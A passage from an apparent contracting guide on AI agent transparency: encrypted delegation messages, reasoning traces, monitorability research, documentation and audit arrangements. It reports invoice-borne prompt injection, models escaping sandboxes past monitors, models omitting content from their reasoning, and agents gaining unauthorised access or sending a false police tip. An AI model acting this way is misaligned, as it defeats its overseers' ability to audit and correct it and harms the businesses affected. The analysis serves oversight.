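The pattern of affected models fits the distillation theory fairly well, since Luna is the version least worth copying. But a gradual rollout starting with the larger models would produce the same pattern, and the theory doesn't easily explain the apparent reversal for GPT-5.5. Some developers suspected that OpenAI was protecting the prompts it uses to make agents divide up work. That now seems less likely, because OpenAI publishes the standing instructions for its hosted multi-agent mode in its guide.

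Privacy could explain why OpenAI passes encrypted messages through the customer's computer instead of storing them, but it does not justify hiding them from the customer, who already has the invoices and files they refer to. If privacy is the reason, OpenAI loses almost nothing by leaving a readable copy on the customer's computer. If the reason is to prevent distillation, a readable copy removes much of the protection, and OpenAI will want something in return, such as a limit on volume or a ban on passing the copies on. An operator should therefore ask which reason applies before it discusses the wording of a clause.

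### A readable copy beside the encrypted one

Under Remizov's proposed remedy, the subagent would still receive its task through the encrypted channel, but the main agent would also have to fill in a readable field, which Codex would save in the local history and traces. Codex would reject an empty field. Remizov's modified version of Codex has three modes: encrypted only, encrypted with a readable audit copy, and readable throughout.

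The proposal limits each message to 8 kilobytes. If agents at the larger company in the storage example delegate three times in each of their 2,000 daily runs, the messages would take up at most 48 megabytes a day, a fifth of the size of the company's action log.

One weakness of this design is that the main agent's model writes both the encrypted task and the readable field, and it might shorten or tidy up the readable version. A fraudster who plants commands in an invoice could also instruct the agent to write something harmless in the readable field. An auditor who relied on that field would then see a description of the instruction rather than the instruction itself.

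The provider can correct this more easily than the operator can. In step 2 of the hand-off, OpenAI's server has the readable task, so it could make the copy from the same text it encrypts. If OpenAI preferred to keep Remizov's design, it could return a hash of the task it delivered, and the operator could check the readable field against the hash. A contract should require the copy to match, word for word, the text that the subagent received.

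Vaughan also suggests ways to manage without OpenAI's help, some much more reliable than others. An operator can tell the main agent to write its intentions in a file before it delegates, but the model may not comply, and the file has the same weakness as Remizov's readable field. The operator can also run a small program before each delegation to record the details, but that program may receive only the task's name and the ciphertext. The dependable method is to run two separate sessions and have the operator's own software pass the instruction between them as ordinary text. A developer who wants a dozen agents working on a large program would find this laborious, but the wholesaler delegates one routine check and could send the same wording every time.

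### The position in December 2026

OpenAI still encrypts messages between agents in at least one current product, the multi-agent mode it is testing in its hosted model interface. In this mode, the customer receives ciphertext for the task that creates a subagent and for messages that agents send each other. OpenAI's guide to the mode, which covers the GPT-6.2 models, mentions no option for a readable copy.

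The customer can read the task's name, the sender, the recipient, and a setting that determines how much of the earlier conversation the subagent received. OpenAI's sample code also displays the text that subagents write as ordinary output. But this mode does not provide reasoning summaries, so a wholesaler that used it could read neither the instruction to its subagent nor a summary of the main agent's reasoning.

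The guide adds that every agent in the group has access to the same tools. A subagent told to check a bank account could therefore also pay money into it, if the wholesaler had given the main agent a payment tool. An auditor who found a payment by a subagent would have a strong reason to ask for the message that led to it.

Anthropic seems to have left delegation readable in Claude Code, its competing coding agent. Vaughan, citing another company's guide, describes an option that shows each delegation with the subagent's role and its part of the task. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that a provider can sell a capable agent without hiding these messages. The evidence about Google is even weaker. In *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of its Antigravity coding tool complains that the agent does too much out of sight and asks for visible reasoning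 steps and clearer displays of changes. The post shows that at least one customer disliked the display, but it is not evidence of encryption.

### Instructions, reasoning and summaries are different requests

*Codex Is Still Open Source* explains that it is misleading to call all these records the model's "internal state", because reasoning is part of how one model reaches its answer, whereas a delegation message makes another agent act. A provider can use that label to refuse to disclose any of them. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the delegation message is part of what caused the deletion, as a manager's email to an employee would be, and few companies would let a supplier delete such an email from their archive.

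The main agent can include reasoning in a delegation message, such as "The sender's address differs by one letter from the usual one, so check whether this invoice is genuine." A provider could argue that it has to protect that sentence as reasoning. The simplest answer is to define a delegation message as any text one agent sends to another, because the text then serves as an instruction or evidence for the second agent, whatever it contains.

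| Item | What the operator loses without it | What the provider risks by giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation message | The means to tell a bad instruction from bad work, and to see whether planted text spread from one agent to another | Examples of how its models divide up work, which a rival could use for training |
| Reasoning trace | Signs of what the agent noticed, considered and dismissed | Good training material for a rival, clues about safeguards, and exposure of private data |
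| Reasoning summary | A quick indication of where to look | A small gain for a rival |

A summary is not a reliable substitute for the agent's full reasoning, because the model that writes it may leave out the one remark that matters. Even if the summary of the wholesaler's run doesn't mention the new bank account, the agent may have reasoned about the account at length.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

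In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, on how well people can oversee AI agents. The paper distinguishes three purposes of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. The wholesaler's finance director is investigating an incident, but most of the evidence below is about monitoring. A monitor has to decide whether something is wrong before anyone knows the outcome, whereas the finance director already knows that the money has gone and mainly needs to find out why.

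An agent's reasoning is most useful when its actions look innocent. Suppose that in two runs the agent looks up the supplier, updates the register and pays the invoice. In the first, it fails to detect that the account number is new. In the second, it detects the change and identifies it as suspicious, but pays anyway because its instructions stress prompt payment. The action logs could be identical, but the wholesaler would need a better check in the first case and different instructions in the second. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

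AI companies themselves treat reasoning traces as useful evidence, so a provider can hardly tell a customer that the traces have no value for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and acknowledges that the company has relied partly on the chain of thought (another name for the reasoning trace). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

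AISI also tested a monitor that read only actions, while models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment, as instructed. Recent models escaped undetected more often than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the monitor caught almost all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. The models had their usual safeguards switched off, so the results provide little evidence of how often a payment agent would misbehave. They do suggest that a live check on actions alone will miss more as models improve, which strengthens the case for having somebody read the reasoning as well.

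### Why a trace may not explain the action

A trace can give an incomplete or wrong account of what caused an action. The model may reach a decision without writing down the reason, or write a plausible reason that had little effect on what it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more work on reading models' reasoning because this method showed promise for detecting an intention to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might become less useful as developers change how they build models.

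Evidence from 2026 supports that warning. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models could do without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Mathematics is a poor guide to office work, but a recent model could plausibly make a decision that might take a clerk five minutes, such as whether to accept a new bank account, and leave nothing in the trace to explain it.

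Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little of this control, and treated the limitation as reassuring. AISI's December results show that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

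OpenAI's November study offers some causes. Base models that predict text better, and models with certain changes to their architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, similarly concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the same trade-off, with better performance but less certainty about what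 the model was doing.

An investigator should therefore treat a trace as a lead and check it against the action log. Suppose the agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed the new account by email, but the log shows that the agent opened no such email. The statement is false, but it still helps the investigator find the step where the error arose. If the trace doesn't mention the account, the investigator can't conclude that the agent overlooked it.

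The decline in written reasoning also affects what an operator should bargain for, because a right to every trace will probably be worth less with each new model. Delegation messages should keep their value for longer, since a main agent can decide without writing down its reasons but has to tell a subagent what to do. That would change only if agents began to exchange something other than human language. A contract can guard against this by requiring messages between agents to be in language a person can read.

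### Five levels of disclosure

The levels below run from least to most disclosure, though the order of the second and third is debatable, since they reveal different things.

#### No reasoning and no delegation messages

Relying on the action log alone is the safest choice for the provider and the simplest for everyone. It also avoids storing text that may repeat passwords or personal data. The log may be enough for a single agent doing low-risk work, as OpenAI's use of its Codex logs suggests.

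It is not enough when several agents share a task, because the operator then can't tell which of them went wrong. A broader objection is that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue this in *Suspicious Minds*, and add that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026. Agents inside OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini got out of another company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

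The victims of such incidents have no contract with the provider and cannot see its records, so somebody has to be able to reconstruct events on their behalf. This is a convincing argument against keeping the reasoning secret from everyone, but a weaker one for giving each business customer a full copy, since a regulator or an independent investigator could read it instead. A disclosure clause also cannot fully address the concern, because a provider cannot hand over reasoning that its model never wrote.

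#### Summaries

Several providers already offer summaries, and in the distillation experiments described earlier, summaries gave a copier only a modest advantage. An operator has little reason to refuse them and should make sure its software requests and saves them.

However, a summary does little to settle a dispute between the wholesaler and the provider about why the agent paid, because the provider controls both the trace and the model that summarised it. Summaries are also missing where the operator may need them most, such as in OpenAI's multi-agent mode.

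#### A readable copy of delegation messages

This shows the operator the instructions given to each subagent and keeps the reasoning hidden. The instructions are short and bear directly on who was at fault, and Codex users could read them at no extra charge until June 2026.

Encryption protects the provider less than it might seem to against its main concern, that rivals could collect the messages and train on them. A rival who runs the agent can already see the subagent's tool calls and results, and can guess many of the tasks from them. An auditor, however, needs the exact words. A provider that is still worried could supply readable copies only to verified business customers, or limit how many it releases in a day. The copies may contain bank details, so the operator needs to apply the same masking and deletion rules to them as to the rest of the log.

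The delegated instructions do not explain why the main agent worded them as it did. If the main agent asked the subagent to check only the format of the account number, the wholesaler would know what went wrong but might still wonder whether the main agent had considered fraud.

#### Traces on request after an incident

The provider releases the reasoning for a few named runs after something has gone wrong, which is too little to be much help to anyone trying to copy the model. Who should read that reasoning, and how confidential they must keep it, is a separate decision.

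Encrypted reasoning makes this practical for an operator that runs its own harness. After the bad payment, the wholesaler could send back the encrypted blocks from that morning and ask OpenAI to decrypt them for an agreed reader. If the reader could watch the decryption, they could confirm that the text came unaltered from the blocks the wholesaler had kept.

For this arrangement to work, the operator has to save the blocks in its log as they arrive, before the harness shortens the conversation and drops them. The provider has to keep the key for as long as the operator keeps the log. If the harness runs in the provider's cloud, the duty to stop deleting records after an incident should cover the reasoning too.

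The provider may also be at fault, which would give it a reason to delay or to define "incident" narrowly. A clause should set a deadline and list the triggers, such as a loss above €5,000 or any unauthorised change to a supplier's bank details. Even a prompt and honest release may not help the wholesaler if the model wrote nothing about the account.

#### Full traces for every run

An operator with every trace could run its own monitor on the agent's reasoning and stop a payment before it left the bank. It would also not depend on the provider's goodwill after an incident. This is a serious advantage for a hospital or an electricity network, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

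The arguments against disclosing the traces are the distillation risk, the private data in them and their volume. A person would need almost 20 minutes to read a DeepSeek-R1 trace of the average length in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An operator would have to use another AI model to read them, and might have to rent it from the same provider. A high-risk operator could instead ask the provider to monitor the traces itself, using criteria the two have agreed, and to send alerts with the time and the tool call concerned. The operator would then have to trust the provider's monitor, but could test it by planting a few suspicious invoices.

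The sensible request for most operators is a readable copy of every delegation message, reasoning summaries where available, and reasoning traces on request for named incidents. If the provider will agree to only one of these, it should be the delegation messages. If it refuses even those, the wholesaler can leave multi-agent mode off for any run that can move money or change a supplier's details, and pass instructions between separate sessions itself.

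## Specify the documentation and the notices of change

The wholesaler's log shows that its agent changed a supplier's bank details without asking anyone, but not whether the provider already knew that the agent sometimes did this or had advised customers to keep it away from supplier registers. To find that out, the operator needs documents that describe the agent, and it needs them before anything goes wrong. It also needs notice when those documents become inaccurate, because a provider can change a hosted agent overnight.

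### Why a model card is not enough

Many developers already publish model cards, one of the kinds of summary that US federal agencies must request. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) derives 43 requirements for such documents from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. All ten cards included some information about the model's data, training or test results. None explained how the developer keeps the model accurate after release or protects it against attack. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten, so the average card is probably worse. The cards came from a site where people download models. The lack of information about what happens after release matters more for a hosted model, because its provider can alter it at any time.

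Even a perfect model card would leave out most of what makes an agent risky. A model can pay an invoice only when it is connected to a harness, tools and a bank. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties reliability to a deployment: a particular model version, harness, set of tools, credentials, environment and owner at a particular time. An agent with read-only access to a test system carries a very different risk from the same product with live credentials.

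This also limits what an operator can fairly ask of the provider. The provider can document the model, the harness and the default settings, but only the wholesaler can document the tools it connected and the €10,000 limit it set.

### What to ask for

Each item below has a form that tells the operator what it needs without revealing how the provider achieves it.

| Item | What the document should contain | Form that reveals no method |
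|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Tasks the provider has tested, and tasks it advises against | A list, such as "matching invoices to orders: yes; changing bank details without approval: no" |
| Tools and default permissions | Every tool switched on at delivery, what it can read or change, and which actions need approval | Names and permissions, without code |
| Known failures | What goes wrong, in what conditions and how often | Number of failures and number of attempts |
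| Test results | Results for the agent as sold, with the date and the versions of model and harness | Scores and a description of the test, without the test questions |
| Standing instructions | The provider's base instructions on when to act, ask or stop | The text where possible; otherwise each instruction's effect, with a hash of the text |
| Safety filters | Subjects covered, what happens when a filter fires, and how often it blocks legitimate work | Effects and error rates, without rules or thresholds |
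| Data retention | What the provider stores, where, for how long, who can read it, and whether it trains on it | Categories and periods |
| Subcontracted models | Every model that may handle a request, its supplier, and when it does so | Names and conditions, such as "after a filter declines a request", without the full routing rules |
| Incident contact | A staffed address, a response time, and a person who can stop the deletion of records | Nothing here needs protecting |

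Annex XII and the US memorandum M-26-04 call for documents that overlap with this list, but neither requires a provider to state how often a finished agent fails at a given task.

A failure rate means little without the number of attempts. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that makes no wrong payments in 300 test invoices could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about four wrong payments a month on the wholesaler's 400 invoices.

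Averages can also hide a single serious failure. Hsu and colleagues would set separate pass-or-fail conditions, which they call floors, and withhold approval from any agent that misses one, however good its average. The wholesaler might set a floor that the agent must never pay an unchecked account. An agent that broke that rule once would fail, even if it matched 99% of invoices correctly.

The table includes the words "as sold" because a provider may have tested the model without tools, or with approval prompts that are off by default in the customer's version. Results from such a test may be accurate without showing how the product the customer bought behaves.

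The operator should ask how often filters block legitimate work, not how often they miss harmful requests, because a table of missed requests by subject would show an attacker where to try. If the provider discloses that a biology filter wrongly stopped 2 of 1,000 ordinary laboratory invoices, that helps the wholesaler plan, and an attacker learns very little from it.

### What vendors write when customers ask

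The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has a form much like this list. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI to local government. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got top marks for describing its use and limits. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so customers could not compare products.

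The interviews help explain why. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of FactSheets, and some vendors treated theirs as advertisements. Others feared that a rival could obtain their answers under freedom-of-information law. One said of its methods, "that's our edge." Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know the answers themselves.

A private contract can deal with several of these problems. It can keep the answers confidential and require numbers instead of free text. It can also require a reseller to get the missing answers from the model's developer, though a small reseller may have no more leverage than the wholesaler does.

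The study covered voluntary answers, and the vendors interviewed were small or medium-sized, so it doesn't show how a large provider would respond to a binding clause. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for certifying products. That is good advice for a city that negotiates for months, but less useful to a wholesaler that buys online without speaking to anyone at the provider.

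Public information about agents has similar gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what documentation was available for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Entries on safety, evaluation and impact with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on outside testing | 23 of 30 |
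| Agents with published scores on capability tests | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with a system card about the agent itself | 4 of 30 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Agents for business workflows, the kind a wholesaler would probably buy, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects a model automatically, and HubSpot reports a security test without giving the method or results. The index covers only public material, so some of these companies may tell customers more in private. When the researchers asked developers for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

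Developers of the underlying models also scored lower on transparency, averaging 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. These scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index changed its indicators and added companies between the two editions, which accounts for an unknown part of the fall. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

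The new indicators cover several items on the operator's list, including the system prompt, data retention, a change log, and a policy on versions and retirement. They also cover quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. A provider could quantize a model without changing its name, and the customer might notice only that it reads invoices slightly less accurately.

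Companies that focus on business customers were the most open in Wan and colleagues' index, whereas business agents had the most gaps in Staufer and colleagues' index. These results are compatible because the first index rates model developers and the second rates finished agents, most of which run on another developer's model. An operator should not assume that an agent is well documented just because its model is.

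### Why disclosure often changes nothing

Better documents may not change anyone's behaviour. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which laws on disclosing training data fall short.

- **Specification gap.** The required information cannot serve the law's purpose. California makes developers state whether their training data include personal information, which doesn't tell anyone whether a model was trained on *their* information.
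- **Enforcement gap.** Nobody can readily check what the developer wrote. Questioning a model will not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.
- **Impact gap.** The developer publishes accurate information and then neither it nor the public does anything differently.

The paper also criticises the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of the paper's authors worked on. The index lets people compare companies, but leaves unclear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve.

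The criticism also applies to contracts, and a drafter can address much of it by writing next to each document the decision it supports. If the known failures include misread bank details, the finance director continues to require a person to approve every change of account. If the provider's list of substitute models includes an untested one, the wholesaler blocks it. A document that supports no decision should come off the list. This is why the table above has no row for training data, which an invoice agent's operator would rarely act on. A company that uses an agent to rank job applicants would need that row, because skewed data could lead to biased rankings.

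Disclosure requirements are easier to enforce through a contract than under a general law. The operator can compare some of the documents with its own log and withhold part of the fee if the provider doesn't supply them. But a company with one overworked finance clerk may still file every document unread. The most useful disclosures for such a company are those that software can act on, such as a version number, because the software can stop payments when the number changes.

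### Two templates

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers a starting point for the wording. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in July 2026 as draft AI 300-1, and it is intended to become a voluntary international standard. Its template for models has eight headings, but only the one that identifies the model is compulsory, so a nearly empty document could conform.

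A fuller version, called the default profile, recommends a versioning policy, a contact point, and incident reports for models already in use. It requires a retirement date once the provider has planned one. The change log remains optional.

The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters. It leaves out safety filters and complete AI systems because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, has objected to excluding whole systems because many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The omission is serious for an operator of agents, since the wholesaler's loss came from a model, a register and a payment tool working together.

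An operator can still use the draft. Anyone may write a profile that adds headings or makes optional ones compulsory, so a trade association could write one for payment agents, with the rows of the table above. That would stretch the draft's definition of a model, although according to a footnote much of the guidance would still apply to a wider system. Under the draft, documents for customers are also expected to be more comprehensive than public ones, and an operator can quote that passage to a provider that offers only its public model card.

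Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft from September 2026, covers the deployed agent. It is a short signed statement that an agent works reliably within four limits:

- **Autonomy tier**, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits
- **Operational design domain**, meaning the use, data, customers and countries for which the company intends it
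- **Action classes**, twelve in all, which the company sorts into permitted and prohibited
- **Control envelope**, meaning the safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps and spending caps

The wholesaler's agent would be at T4 for invoices below €10,000, provided the payment tool blocked larger ones. The action classes fit the agent less well. They run roughly from harmless and reversible actions to irreversible ones, and an edit to the supplier register would probably count as a reversible internal update. Yet that edit led to €8,400 being paid into the wrong account. The draft requires a profile of several cooperating agents to record what they can do in combination. The profile of a single agent likewise needs to record what it can do by using two tools in succession.

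The evidence for a profile has three levels. At Level 1 the company compiles the profile from its own documents without running the agent. At Level 2 the company tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor tests it. The company rates each of the four limits separately, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. If an assessor has tested the spending caps but the evidence for the autonomy tier comes only from the company's documents, the profile is at Level 1.

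Every profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner. These would ordinarily include:

- use in a new domain
- a more consequential class of action
- the removal of a critical safeguard
- new access or a new accountable owner
- new routes by which agents can delegate to one another
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour tested

The operator will normally know about all of these except a change to the model or harness, which the provider makes in a hosted service. If the provider sends no notices, the wholesaler could keep relying on a profile that should have lapsed weeks before. A partial remedy, suggested in a footnote to the draft, is to let every profile lapse after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it on fresh evidence.

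After an incident, somebody also has to show that the documentation described the agent that actually ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes comparing the versions of the model, tool descriptions and controls in the record of the run with those the documentation lists as in force. The provider's documents should therefore use the same version numbers as the action log.

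### Changes the operator did not make

With version pinning, the operator names an exact, dated version of a model, and the provider keeps serving that version until retiring it. Without a pin, the name "Model A" may refer to one version on Monday and another on Tuesday.

Pinning the model still leaves the provider free to make other changes, such as rewriting its base instructions, adjusting its filters, updating a harness that runs in its cloud or quantizing the model. The contract should pin as much of this as the provider will agree to and require notice of changes to the rest.

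Pinning has drawbacks for both sides. The provider has to keep old versions running, and the operator is left with their known faults. An operator that stays on one version for two years also has to handle more changes at once when it switches. A reasonable compromise is to pin the model version for any run that can move money, test each new version on copies of old invoices, and switch within the notice period.

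The periods in this table are a judgement for a business like the wholesaler.

| Change | Notice | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 30 days | Full test before the switch |
| Substitute model for a single request | A marker in that response | Full test of each permitted substitute, in advance |
| Quantization or a similar change in how the model runs | 14 days | Short test |
| Base instructions | 14 days, with the new text or its effects and a new hash | Test of when the agent asks for approval |
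| Safety filter | Same day, with the subjects affected | Only if the operator's documents touch those subjects |
| Cloud-run harness | 14 days | Short test; full test if approvals or compaction changed |
| New tool or wider default permission | 30 days, and switched off until the operator accepts it | Full test before switching it on |
| Retention period or subcontractor | 30 days | None, unless a different model will answer |
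| Retirement of a model | Six months | Full test of the successor |

A provider shouldn't have to wait 14 days to close a security hole, so the clause can let it make urgent changes at once and give notice within one working day. Changes to filters need only same-day notice because attackers could learn from an early warning how long a weakness will stay open.

Too many notices would be nearly as bad as none, since a clerk who gets three a week will stop reading them. The contract could limit notices to changes that may affect which actions the agent takes, when it asks for approval, or who can see the operator's data. A provider could then leave out a change it considered minor, so the new version number should appear in the log even when no notice is due. The notices should also be machine-readable.

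#### Silent routing

A substitute model can keep a service running when the usual one declines a request or is overloaded. The wholesaler can do without one, because if its chosen model is unavailable, the run can stop and the invoice can be processed the next day. A company whose agent answers urgent calls from customers might reasonably prefer a weaker model to no answer, and should then name the substitutes it will accept.

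If the wholesaler runs its own harness, its payment tool can enforce the choice. The harness gives the tool the name of the model that answered, and the tool rejects any order from a version that isn't on the tested list. In a cloud-run service that records only the name of the model requested, the provider would have to enforce the list. Either way, the operator relies on the provider to report the right name and needs separate tests to check it.

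#### What a fresh test can catch

The wholesaler could keep 100 old invoices for this purpose, including 20 awkward ones that are duplicates, have altered bank details or contain planted commands. It would replace the payment tool with a dummy and run the agent on each invoice three times, because the agent can respond differently to the same task. That gives 60 runs on the awkward invoices.

If the agent handles all 60 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as about 5% by the 3/*n* rule, and repeated runs of the same invoice are weaker evidence than runs of 60 different ones. A test of this size will show if a new version has stopped checking bank details altogether, but it probably won't detect a rise in mistakes from 1% to 2%. The wholesaler needs the provider's larger tests for that, so each notice of a new version should include updated failure rates for the agent as sold.

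#### When a model retires

Six months gives an operator time to test a successor and adjust its instructions, which may work differently on a new model. Under NIST's default profile, a provider can also describe how it will notify customers, delete data and help dependent systems move. The operator should check that any deletion plan preserves records of runs still under investigation.

Retiring a model can also cut an investigation short. Suppose the packaging supplier complains in December about a payment made in March, but the provider retired the model in September. Nobody can rerun the invoice to see whether the agent repeats the mistake. The provider could keep a copy of each retired version for as long as the operator keeps its log, and load it on request for a named incident. Storing the copy costs far less than keeping the model ready for customers, and the weights can stay on the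 provider's servers.

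## Arrange restricted access for what the operator should not hold

With a good log and accurate documents, the wholesaler can establish that its agent changed a supplier's bank details without permission, and which model version did it. It may not know whether the agent detected that the account was new and paid anyway, or whether a filter threshold contributed. The reasoning trace and the filter rules might answer both questions, but the provider has good reasons not to give either to every customer. Someone else can read them and tell the wholesaler what it needs to know.

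Legal scholars have long suggested showing different versions of a secret to different readers. A contract has to specify who the reader is, which event gives them access, and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What triggers access | Who usually pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's attestation | The auditor sees internal records; customers see the conclusions | A yearly schedule | Provider | The scope is too narrow, or the auditor wants to keep the client |
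| Secure-room inspection | A named expert reads the originals and takes no copies | An agreed date, or an incident | Whoever asks for it | The provider controls the room, the hours and what is on the screen |
| Provider-held records released after an incident | An agreed reader sees the records of named runs | An event listed in the contract | Provider for storage, operator for the reader | The provider disputes the trigger or has already deleted the records |
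| Records under a key held by the customer or an escrow agent | Whoever can use the key | The customer's choice, or the escrow terms | Operator | Somebody loses the key, or the stored text turns out to be incomplete |
| Review by a regulator | The authority; the operator may see only a published decision | A complaint, a reported incident or the authority's own decision | The public | The authority has no power over the matter or no time for it |
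| Court protective order | Lawyers and approved experts | A lawsuit | Each side, until the court decides on costs | It comes late and costs more than a small loss is worth |

### Auditors who report only conclusions

SOC 2 is the usual American form of security attestation. A company describes its system and asserts that its controls, such as limits on who can open customer data, meet published criteria. An independent accounting firm tests the assertion and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Customers read the report under a confidentiality agreement and learn which tests the auditor ran and which controls failed, but they do not see the underlying records.

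Many providers already have such a report, but an operator should check what it covers. Only security is compulsory. The provider chooses whether to include other subjects, such as processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), and can leave out its subcontractors. The report doesn't explain why an agent paid an invoice, but the same method could cover claims that matter to an operator.

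Zhao adapts to agents a precondition from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before starting, an auditor asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable. For a claim about an agent, this means specifying the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our model is safe for payments" fails this test, but "In November, every response to this customer named the model that produced it" could pass, because an auditor can compare the responses with the provider's routing log.

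One wrong name in that log would contradict the claim, but the auditor would need a complete log for the month to support it. If the provider had lost an hour of entries, the right verdict would be "inconclusive". A contract should allow that verdict as well as pass and fail, because an auditor limited to those two will be tempted to guess.

This approach works better for checking routing, filters and data retention than for checking a model's intentions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor's conclusion on such a subject is mostly a judgement, and readers who can't see the evidence can rely on little except the auditor's reputation.

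### What a serious outside review needs

The most ambitious reviews so far come from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, which the leading providers withhold from their customers. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that no outsider can read its models' reasoning, though it can still argue about who should and on what terms.

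In October 2026 METR proposed independent assessments of how well models' behaviour matches what their developers intend, known as alignment. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will be able to:

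- question checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training
- read transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks, from both training and testing
- see the records of the system that monitors the model for misbehaviour
- choose its own priorities and run its own experiments, within agreed limits on access and resources

The computing access matters as much as the transcripts because it lets an assessor run the model again with a detail changed and see whether the behaviour changes, while a transcript shows only one run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

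According to The Decoder, METR would want still more after an incident: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, and interviews with staff. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

The inquiry into the agents that broke into Hugging Face shows how narrow a first inquiry can be. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, were limited to one week of activity and seven agreed questions. They couldn't run the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Even with that narrow scope, they used about $400,000 worth of model time at list prices, at OpenAI's expense, to get through the material.

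The wholesaler needs far less than that. To investigate one bad payment, a reader would need the transcript and reasoning from that morning, the chance to run the same invoice perhaps 20 times on the same model and harness, and written answers from one engineer. If the agent accepted the new account in 15 of 20 runs, the fault would clearly not be a one-off.

### Inspection in a secure room

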